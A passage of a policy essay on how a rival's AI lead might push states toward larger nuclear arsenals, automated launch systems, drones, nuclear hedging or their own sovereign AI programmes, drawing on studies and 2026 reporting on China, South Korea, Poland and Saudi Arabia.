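China has the fastest-growing arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 620 warheads. The Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. By January 2025, China had finished or nearly finished about 350 new silos for intercontinental missiles, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 by the start of that year, China would have to add about 95 a year, but its estimated stockpile grew by only about 20 during 2025. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that China is heading for around 1,500 by 2035, but the Pentagon left that projection out of its last three annual reports. Kristensen and colleagues consider 1,500 by 2035 feasible if several uncertain assumptions hold, including that China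 produces more plutonium, possibly in two new reactors that it describes as civilian.

American forecasts of Chinese warheads have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice what the Pentagon eventually reported. Today's figure is also partly guesswork. Kristensen and colleagues can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, and nobody outside China has confirmed that the silos hold any.

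The silos could help to protect China's deterrent by hiding which of them hold missiles, even though anyone can find the silos themselves in commercial satellite images. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its three largest silo fields, and an attacker that did not know which silos were full would have to hit them all. At two warheads per silo, 350 silos would absorb 700 warheads, almost a fifth of the American stockpile. An attacker would also have trouble telling which launchers for China's DF-26 missile had nuclear warheads, since the missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) estimates that China has about 300 of these launchers but only about 100 nuclear warheads for them.

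China could also fire the missiles before an attack reached them, in which case k would no longer matter. The new silos hold solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can launch quickly. The Pentagon says China's early-warning satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. It also says large ground radars can probably confirm the warning. Kristensen and Korda think China is moving towards the American and Russian practice of being ready to launch on warning. However, China still seems to store most of its warheads away from its missiles, and in November 2025 it repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

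A country that launches on warning risks launching in response to a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong and did not pass the warning to his superiors. Better AI might catch such errors, but it might also make them harder to question. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, and that AI will leave them less time to judge for themselves.

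China's motives are disputed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, thinks China may simply want to be able to absorb a first strike and retaliate in proportion. Some senior American officials have said it wants to match or surpass the United States. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China will reach parity, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* quotes a statement in which the Chinese government denies being in an arms race.

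AI cannot explain why China's nuclear build-up began. Analysts found the new silo fields in satellite images in 2021, before ChatGPT and before most governments saw AI as part of a contest for world power. American missile defences, accurate conventional weapons and a possible war over Taiwan are more plausible reasons. AI could still influence how far China goes. A government that expected AI to find its mobile launchers might reasonably prefer silos and early launch, which do not depend on concealment. China's present forces are as consistent with the older concerns as with a fear of AI.

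### Delegated and automated launch

Early launch still requires a leader who is alive and able to give the order. If an AI-assisted attack on command networks seemed possible, a government might give others the authority to launch. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went further. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

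A government could remove the officer as well. This would make retaliation more certain, but it might also help a state threaten others. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is usually hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. An automated launch system might make a threat believable in the same way, since it would launch regardless of the consequences unless it was programmed to take them into account.

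*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), published in a journal in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Every participant first read an ambiguous warning from Putin, which did not mention nuclear weapons, that NATO must not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Participants then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when it detected the NATO attack.

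The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about 400 for each version. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation added to the effect. People who read the automated version put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher, and the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. Of those who read the automated version, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group.

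The wording may have helped, because participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second experiment, which they ran in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public. The automated threat was still more believable than the human one, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to cross the line.

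The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament, each of whom read both versions. On average they put the chance of a Russian nuclear launch at 34 per cent after the ambiguous warning, 38.5 per cent if Putin would decide and 39 per cent if a computer would. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Yet support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when a computer would decide than when Putin would. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

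Nine percentage points is only about ten of the 117 MPs, and on the full seven-point scale the difference was just 0.18. The participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find this very hard to confirm, and might suspect that the Russian leader could still switch it off. The experiments also concern a state that uses nuclear threats to protect a conquest. A disadvantaged state that only wants to deter a first strike has less need of automation to make its threat credible, since its enemy already expects it to retaliate if it can.

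Automated launch would also give an attacker a new target. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some teams could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the teams that had the exploit launched a nuclear attack. A state that automated its arsenal because it feared AI-assisted hacking might therefore make that hacking more dangerous.

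No nuclear-armed state is known to have handed the launch decision to AI. Kristensen and Korda assume that its main uses in nuclear command are still in support work such as maintenance and training. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. American law calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of them. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast was not aware of Donald Trump having withdrawn from that agreement. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Schwartz and Horowitz do not mention one by Russia, which has the most experience with such systems.

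### Drones and cyber tools as substitutes

Most disadvantaged states have no nuclear arsenal to enlarge, and building a first one is a much larger step. Cheap drones let them threaten tanks, ships and aircraft that they could not afford to match. In Ukraine, both armies use small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each and carry a camera for the operator to steer by. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's camera-guided drones failed to reach their targets, and that drones worked best alongside artillery.

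AI could improve those odds, even if it isn't frontier AI. When jamming cuts the link to the operator, software on the drone can keep it on course for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The software runs on small, cheap chips. But Ukraine still depends on foreign parts, and many of the motors and batteries in its drones come from China.

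Ukraine had its greatest success at sea. It had almost no navy after the first weeks of the invasion, but its missiles and explosive drone boats sank several Russian warships and drove most of the Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol, which helped Ukraine resume grain exports. On land, drones have inflicted very heavy losses on attacking forces on both sides. But they have not expelled the Russian army, which still held about a fifth of the country in 2025, and they could not replace the expensive interceptors that Ukraine needs against ballistic missiles.

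Iran had less success against a stronger opponent. It has an old air force, so it invested in missiles and in long-range drones that cost perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each. In 2019 drones and cruise missiles briefly halved Saudi Arabia's oil production in an attack that the United States blamed on Iran. But when Iran sent about 1,000 drones and 550 ballistic missiles against Israel in June 2025, Israel and its partners stopped nearly all the drones, and the missiles did most of the damage. Iran's weapons also didn't stop Israeli aircraft from bombing the country almost unopposed, or American bombers from attacking its nuclear sites.

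Distance explains part of the difference. A Ukrainian drone may fly only a few kilometres to a target at the front, while an Iranian one takes hours to reach Israel, which gives the defenders plenty of warning. Iran also faced opponents with much better intelligence, and AI may widen that advantage. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has since used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

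Cyberattacks have been a poorer substitute so far. In 2012 a virus that American officials linked to Iran erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, but oil production continued. Russia, the stronger side, disabled thousands of satellite modems as it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Ukrainian forces found other ways to communicate. These attacks predate AI models that can discover software flaws on their own, so they are weak evidence about what a small state could do with such a model, though its enemies would be using similar models to repair their systems.

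Cheap weapons can also hit nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at bomber bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. Some of those bombers can carry nuclear weapons, so Ukraine slightly reduced Russia's nuclear forces despite having no nuclear weapons of its own. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. India also struck Pakistani bases with suspected nuclear roles in May 2025, and both countries deliberately kept the fighting conventional, according to Kristensen and Korda. In a worse crisis, a nuclear-armed state might mistake such an attack for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear arsenal.

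### Do arms races lead to war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace used 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 to test whether arms races make war more likely. In 28 of the disputes both sides had been in an arms race, and 23 of those ended in war. Only three of the other 71 did.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted many pairs of countries in the two world wars as separate cases, so a few large wars produced most of his result. In 1983 Paul Diehl counted the disputes again, measured military build-ups differently, and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war. Ten of the 13 wars in his data began without a mutual build-up. In 1997 Susan Sample found that build-ups did make escalation more likely, but her later work found a much weaker link after 1945. Nuclear weapons may explain the change. The United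 States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and never fought each other directly.

A harder problem is that arms races and wars may share a cause. Two governments that both claim the same province are likely to arm against each other and more likely to fight, even if the weapons themselves don't make war more likely. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to address this in 2005 by comparing only countries that were already rivals. Arms races were still associated with a higher chance of war. But some rivals are more hostile than others, and hostility is difficult to measure, so the comparison only partly solves the problem.

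Charles Glaser has argued that an arms race can be a sensible response to a dangerous situation, in which case the danger may come more from the situation than from the weapons. A rival's lead in AI could create such a situation, giving a weaker state reason both to enlarge its arsenal and to consider attacking before it fell further behind. A limit on warheads would then slow the build-up without removing the reason to attack.

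## Seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons

A country without nuclear weapons could try to build them. A government that fears for its independence and cannot afford frontier AI might decide that a few nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would protect it more cheaply and reliably than a late start in AI. With its own weapons, it would not need to trust a foreign supplier or give up some of its freedom to a coalition. Bracken believes that nuclear weapons already matter more in world politics than they did during the Cold War, for second- and third-tier countries as well as superpowers.

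### What a first bomb would cost

| | Frontier AI | A first nuclear arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars, and more with each generation of chips | A few hundred million dollars for a handful of simple bombs; billions a year for a force like France's |
| Time | Several years for data centres and power supply, with no fixed end because the frontier moves | Usually a decade or more |
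| Infrastructure | Advanced chips, electricity and skilled researchers | Enrichment or reprocessing plants, which suppliers rarely sell, and a way to deliver the weapon |
| Main danger during construction | Suppliers withhold chips | Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes |

South Africa built six simple bombs, mostly in the 1980s, and its officials later put the cost at a few hundred million dollars. That is a tiny fraction of private investment in American AI in 2024. But only a small arsenal is this cheap, and an attacker might find and destroy it. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of launchers, a country with ten would have half a launcher left on average. France, by contrast, spends more than €5 billion a year on nuclear forces that it expects to survive an attack.

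A state seeking a nuclear weapon is in the most danger in the years before its first one is ready. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country built a bomb. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They launched a war in 2026, partly to destroy Iran's ability to develop a nuclear weapon, according to AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026). Data centres are also large and easy to find, but a middle power that builds one has more reason to worry about its chip supply than about an air raid.

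A bomb might deter an invasion by an army with better AI, but it would not stop cyberattacks or help an economy that was falling behind. A German bomb would not have restored German companies' access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) finds that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely than other pairs to fight each other indirectly. A new nuclear state would not necessarily save money on its army either, because the risk of accidental nuclear escalation may require it to keep larger conventional forces, according to a formal model in Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*.

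### After the American monopoly

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years, but the British case is closer to the position of American allies today. British scientists had helped build the wartime bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain tested one in 1952, and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958.

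Britain's response to being cut off from nuclear technology is good evidence that an ally may react strongly to losing access to a technology, and that its own programme can help it regain that access. But Britain responded by building nuclear weapons, so a country that followed its example after an AI cut-off would build AI. The case is therefore poor evidence that such a country would seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons instead.

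China fits the substitution argument better. Its leaders decided to build a bomb in 1955, after American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons in the Korean War. China was very poor at the time and could not hope to match American conventional forces. It tested a bomb in 1964. By then France had one too, and President Kennedy had warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s, though there are only nine today.

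North Korea is the most recent state to acquire nuclear weapons. In April 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq, its government said the war showed that a country needed a powerful deterrent to protect itself. In January 2016, two days after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, its state news agency said that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes. Iraq had ended its programme about a decade before the invasion. Libya agreed to dismantle its programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi.

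Neither country had a bomb to give up, though, and Libya was a long way from building one. These cases also cannot explain why North Korea started its programme, because it had been running the reactor that made its plutonium since 1986. They are better evidence of why it won't stop, although its government has an obvious interest in publicising a lesson that justifies its conduct. North Korea's success surprised scholars. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes Vipin Narang and Nicholas Miller, who wrote that according to most academic theories "North Korea was never supposed to get the bomb".

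### Why most capable states never built one

Many countries could have built nuclear weapons but did not. Sweden and Switzerland studied the idea for years and dropped it. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end secret programmes, and Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

*Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) argues that a state builds a bomb only if it has both the will and the opportunity. It has the will when it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally, and the opportunity when its own forces, or an ally's, are strong enough to deter an attack on the unfinished programme. The book quotes a Brazilian navy minister who thought a bomb would be "stupid" because Brazil had no threats. It also quotes Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who said in 1974 that his country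 would not pay for a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. Bhutto had already told his scientists in 1972 to start work on a bomb, so he was probably bargaining for conventional arms.

On this account, the states with the most reason to want nuclear weapons are often too weak to finish building them. North Korea was an exception because its artillery could devastate Seoul and it had China as an ally. A large American lead in AI could make this mismatch worse by giving hostile states more reason to want nuclear weapons while helping American intelligence find their programmes and American forces destroy them.

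Some statistical evidence suggests that threats and alliances affect whether countries seek nuclear weapons. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimated each country's yearly chance of exploring, pursuing or acquiring them. Countries with long-standing rivals and frequent military disputes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, while an alliance with a great power made this less likely. Economic development raised the chance up to a point, and openness to trade lowered it.

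Other researchers have struggled to reproduce such results. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, ran a similar model on 165 countries over the same years and found that having a nuclear-armed ally made no clear difference. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were about a fifth as likely as other countries to start a nuclear weapons programme, but countries that do not want a bomb are also the most likely to sign. Each additional land border raised the chance by about 19 per cent. The model uses borders to measure danger, which is crude, since Brazil has ten and South Korea has one.

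Poor Toulabi also cites a 2016 review by Mark Bell, who found that most of the proposed causes of proliferation did little to explain or predict it. Fewer than two dozen countries have seriously tried to build nuclear weapons, so a few unusual cases can change a study's results. None of these studies could measure the effect of an AI lead, because no state had one.

### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

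By the mid-1980s, American officials were publicly calling chemical and biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb". By the end of the decade, they were warning that as many as two dozen countries had such weapons or were seeking them. If the label is right, a disadvantaged state that found even a nuclear programme too expensive might choose chemical or biological weapons instead.

Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested the idea with data on which countries pursued or possessed each kind of weapon from 1945 to 2000. They counted 33 states that had pursued chemical weapons and 16 that had pursued biological ones. They estimated the yearly chance that a country would start a new programme, given the other weapons it had or wanted, its income, its treaty commitments and several other factors. A state pursuing chemical weapons was about 13 times as likely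 to start pursuing nuclear weapons as one with no chemical programme. Governments that wanted one kind of weapon often wanted another, so the weapons seemed to be complements at that stage. But states that had nuclear weapons almost never started a chemical or biological programme. Horowitz and Narang concluded that a nuclear arsenal satisfied the demand for the other weapons.

Poor Toulabi found a simpler explanation. In their data, every nuclear-armed state had acquired chemical weapons before it got nuclear weapons, and most had biological weapons too. These states already had programmes, so they did not start new ones. He also found that the study relied heavily on unverifiable American allegations, and that its statistical file left out some programmes listed in the published article.

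He built a new dataset with fewer programmes and ran the same models on it. Once he included the control variables, neither having nor seeking nuclear weapons had a statistically significant effect on whether a state began a chemical or biological programme. Income had no significant effect on the pursuit of chemical weapons in either study, which is some evidence against the theory that poor states are more likely to seek them.

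Poor Toulabi seems too confident in calling this strong evidence against the idea of a "poor man's atomic bomb". His best estimate is still that a state seeking nuclear weapons was three times as likely as others to begin a chemical programme, though there were so few cases that this could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the historical data do not show states using chemical or biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones.

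In a separate comparison of cases, Poor Toulabi found that governments rarely started chemical or biological weapons programmes because a rival had nuclear weapons. More often, the rival had chemical or biological weapons or a stronger conventional army, and some governments faced unrest at home. A state whose neighbour gained a much better army through AI would fit this pattern. However, nearly every country has now joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and members have rarely started new programmes.

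Chemical and biological weapons have also been poor deterrents. Iraq had both in 1991, and the American-led coalition attacked it anyway. The United States had warned that its response to their use would be "absolutely overwhelming", in the words of a former defence secretary quoted in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000), and Iraq did not use them against the coalition. Syria had built up a chemical arsenal partly to offset Israel's nuclear weapons, but agreed to surrender it in 2013 when the United States threatened air strikes.

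### Nuclear hedging

A government can keep the option of a nuclear bomb open by developing the ability to build one fairly quickly, without building it. This strategy is called nuclear hedging. Ariel Levite, who described it in 2002, had in mind a lead time of several weeks to a few years.

Hedging is attractive because much of the technology has civilian uses. Japan has a large nuclear industry and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. It says it wants the material for reactor fuel, and international inspectors monitor the stockpile. Japan's neighbours and the United States nevertheless know that it could build a bomb if it changed its mind, and the United States has to consider what Japan might do if it lost faith in American protection.

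Hedging went badly wrong for Iran, which insisted that its programme was peaceful while enriching uranium far beyond what power reactors need. This brought it close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but left it without a weapon to deter them. Japan has hedged safely because it accepts inspections and because the United States, the country most able to attack its plants, is its ally.

Some governments deliberately leave others unsure how far their weapons programmes have advanced. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, modelled this "deterrence by doubt" and found that it was the best arrangement only under limited conditions and otherwise led to arming and conflict. Saddam Hussein later told American interrogators that he had resisted full inspections because he did not want Iran to see how weak Iraq was. The doubt he created helped the United States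 justify its invasion.

### Regional chains

One country's weapons programme can prompt a neighbour to start its own, because it creates a new threat and may make the neighbour feel inferior. The clearest example began in 1964 with China's first nuclear test. India had lost a border war to China two years earlier, and it tested its own device in 1974. Pakistan was already working on a bomb by then, having lost a war with India in 1971 and, with it, what is now Bangladesh, home to more than half its population. India's test made that work more urgent. When India tested again in May 1998, Pakistan followed within weeks.

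Most chains of proliferation have ended much earlier. Israel probably had nuclear weapons by 1967. Iraq, Libya and Syria all started programmes, but no Arab state has acquired a bomb. North Korea first tested one in 2006, yet neither Japan nor South Korea has built one in the 20 years since. Both could have done so, but they had American protection and a lot to lose from sanctions. India and Pakistan, which did build nuclear weapons, were less confident that friendly states would protect them.

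If either Japan or South Korea acquired nuclear weapons, the other might do the same. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports an American survey that found support for nuclear weapons in either country could rise rapidly if the other acquired them first. People don't always predict their own reactions well, and governments have resisted public opinion on this subject before. But a South Korean bomb would shock Japan much more than another North Korean test, because an American ally would have armed itself and Washington would have failed to prevent it.

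### The debates of 2026

The South Korean public is far keener on nuclear weapons than the government. A Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults in August 2026 found 65 per cent in favour of the country having its own nuclear weapons and 30 per cent against, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Even among those who saw no risk of North Korea starting a war, 58 per cent were in favour. The government has repeatedly said it does not intend to build nuclear weapons, because of the threat of sanctions, according to *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sputnik adds that Seoul announced a plan in May for submarines powered by low-enriched uranium. The submarines would give the country more experience with nuclear technology, though they would not be nuclear weapons.

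The East Asia Institute in Seoul has separately surveyed South Koreans on whether they would support nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat persists. Support fell from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 58.5 per cent in 2023, after the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear deterrence, and rebounded to 71.4 per cent in 2024 as North Korea and Russia drew closer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) reports the latest figure, 69.1 per cent in July 2026. That survey took place about a month after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. Support was only 1.6 points higher than in 2025, which could easily be sampling error, so there is no sign that the cutoff made South Koreans more supportive of nuclear weapons.

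Poland's president and government disagree over nuclear weapons. President Karol Nawrocki said in February that Poland should work towards a nuclear capability, while respecting international rules, because of the threat from Russia, according to Newsit's *Η Πολωνία πρέπει να αποκτήσει το δικό της πυρηνικό οπλοστάσιο* (2026). The defence minister distanced himself from the idea. Prime Minister Donald Tusk has also spoken of developing autonomous capabilities one day and discussed protection by French nuclear forces, according to *Poland signals possible pursuit of nuclear weapons* from Gamereactor, which mainly covers video games.

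By August the argument in Poland was about NATO's nuclear-sharing programme, under which several European countries host American bombs. A deputy minister said that Poland did not want nuclear warheads, while the defence minister confirmed interest in the programme, according to UNN's *В Польше сделали противоречивые заявления о ядерном оружии* (2026). Notes from Poland's *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that the president's office then criticised the government for rejecting allied weapons. Hosting American bombs would be much easier than building one. Poland has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and Dnews' *Πολωνία* points out that building a bomb would require it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and might lead to sanctions and isolation.

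Saudi Arabia has gone furthest towards hedging. On 22 July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The agreement contains a path to enriching uranium up to 20 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Power reactors mostly use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons need more than 90 per cent, but the same technology can enrich uranium to all of these levels. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. The Arms Control Association believes this increases the risk of a Saudi bomb.

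It is unclear how much enrichment will happen. President Trump posted that there would be none, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026). Two letters on how to carry out the agreement remain classified. The two governments would not decide whether to build a plant until after a two-year study, and any plant might be a "black box" run by American companies, according to Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*. One expert quoted there thinks American involvement will give Washington more influence than if the Saudis had turned to Russia or China. Another thinks allowing any enrichment would be a mistake.

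Saudi Arabia's motive is the possibility of an Iranian bomb. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has repeatedly said that he does not want a bomb but would build one if Iran did, according to Geo News' *US, Saudi Arabia reach landmark civil nuclear power deal* (2026). The US-Saudi agreement could also lead other states to hedge in turn. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with Washington, but it may renegotiate if a neighbour gets better terms.

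None of the South Korean, Polish or Saudi officials quoted in reports of these debates gives AI as a reason for wanting nuclear weapons. They talk about North Korea, Russia and Iran, so the substitution argument is still a prediction. AI could affect the debates indirectly, because all three countries doubt American protection. A government that had seen Washington withdraw an AI model overnight might trust American nuclear promises less, but no official is yet reported to have made that connection.

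### Whether AI makes the weapons easier to build

AI probably helps a government less with building a nuclear weapon than with writing software. The basic physics has been public for decades. The main obstacles are producing the nuclear material, which takes industrial plants, special equipment and time, and keeping the work hidden. AI could help engineers solve problems faster or help officials disguise their purchases. It could also help foreign intelligence agencies notice those purchases or spot a new plant in satellite images.

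Many governments could already make chemical weapons, since they have a chemical industry and trained chemists. AI would not remove the legal and political consequences of doing so. Biological weapons are a greater concern because they depend more on scientific skill and less on large plants, which are easier for inspectors to find. Even so, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and a government would still have to test its work and keep its own population safe.

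In trials of AI's effect on biological risk, researchers often give people with little laboratory training a set of tasks, let some of them use an AI model and compare the results. These trials may help to estimate the danger from a small terrorist group, but they reveal little about the danger from governments, which can hire experienced scientists, equip laboratories and fund years of failed attempts. Experienced scientists may learn nothing from a model that helps novices with basic tasks, but they might save months of work with one that novices cannot use well. To measure the effect on a state, researchers would have to compare expert teams on long projects, and the most relevant experiments would be too dangerous to run.

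## Racing to catch up in AI

When the United States stopped sharing nuclear technology with Britain in 1946, Britain built its own bomb, and many governments would now like to build their own AI. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it by investing in their own computing capacity, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The rest have to find partners, use models that foreign companies publish, or take what they need without permission.

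### Who can copy an innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz set out his adoption-capacity theory, in which cost and reorganisation determine who benefits from a new technology. Money is less of an obstacle when the technology also has civilian buyers, who share development costs. Reorganisation is easier for armed forces that experiment, define their purpose broadly and have few senior officers with a stake in the old methods.

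Nuclear weapons were expensive but fitted easily into air forces that already flew bombers, so the main obstacle to acquiring them was money. Suicide bombing was cheap, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not take it up, while newer groups with fewer settled habits did. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation, and few navies have ever operated more than one or two.

The theory has different implications for building AI models and for using them. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive but requires little of a country's armed forces, because a company does the work. Using a model costs much less, since commercial customers pay for most of its development, but an army or ministry has to change how it operates.

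AI fits the theory badly in one respect, because a finished model, unlike an aircraft carrier, can be copied. A state that obtains the model's weights avoids the cost of training it, but still has to pay for the chips to run it, and for training if it wants a better model.

### Building at home or with partners

South Korea has one of the larger national programmes. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that it plans to install more than 260,000 Nvidia processors in domestic cloud centres. The paper also describes an Indian programme of over 103 billion rupees and state-backed efforts in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Computing capacity on this scale lets a country run models under its own laws, keep sensitive data at home and train models in its own language. But the country still depends on the United States, because Nvidia is American and the US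 government controls exports of its best chips.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that small and middle powers can control how they run and deploy models but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. It estimates that the cost of a leading model multiplies by between two and three and a half each year. At those rates, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years, so a government that could fund one frontier model would soon need far more money for the next.

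States trying to catch up in AI may pool their resources. *Capability club*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR, proposes that the EU share its planned "AI gigafactories" with countries such as Canada and Japan in return for money and access to their computing centres. The EU intends to invest €20 billion in these facilities, which would house up to 100,000 advanced chips. Two AI companies, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, have also signed a merger agreement with strong support from both governments, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026).

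In December 2026 the French and Dutch leaders announced that eight large European companies would work together on AI. Mistral and ASML are to develop computing capacity for advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The group's other projects include AI for car design and low-emission aircraft. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, roughly three per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. Partners can pool money, chips and researchers, but they still have to agree on what to build and who gets to use it.

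Allies could also pool resources with the leading country. If frontier training costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies only three possible developers: big technology companies, national governments and an American-led project with allies. The allied project would be easier to justify than a purely national one but harder to keep secure. Its junior members would have a say in the project but would still depend on the country they were worried about.

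### Published models and copied answers

Open-weight models offer a much cheaper way to catch up. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Once a government has downloaded such a model, nobody can withdraw it. But running a model of this size requires a lot of expensive hardware, and downloading it does not give a government the ability to build its successor. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so a European government that relied on these models to escape American control would depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones.

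Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, can help a laboratory build its own model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China called the claims unfounded and said the technique was common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Distillation is indeed common, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines had used a Moonshot model to generate early training data.

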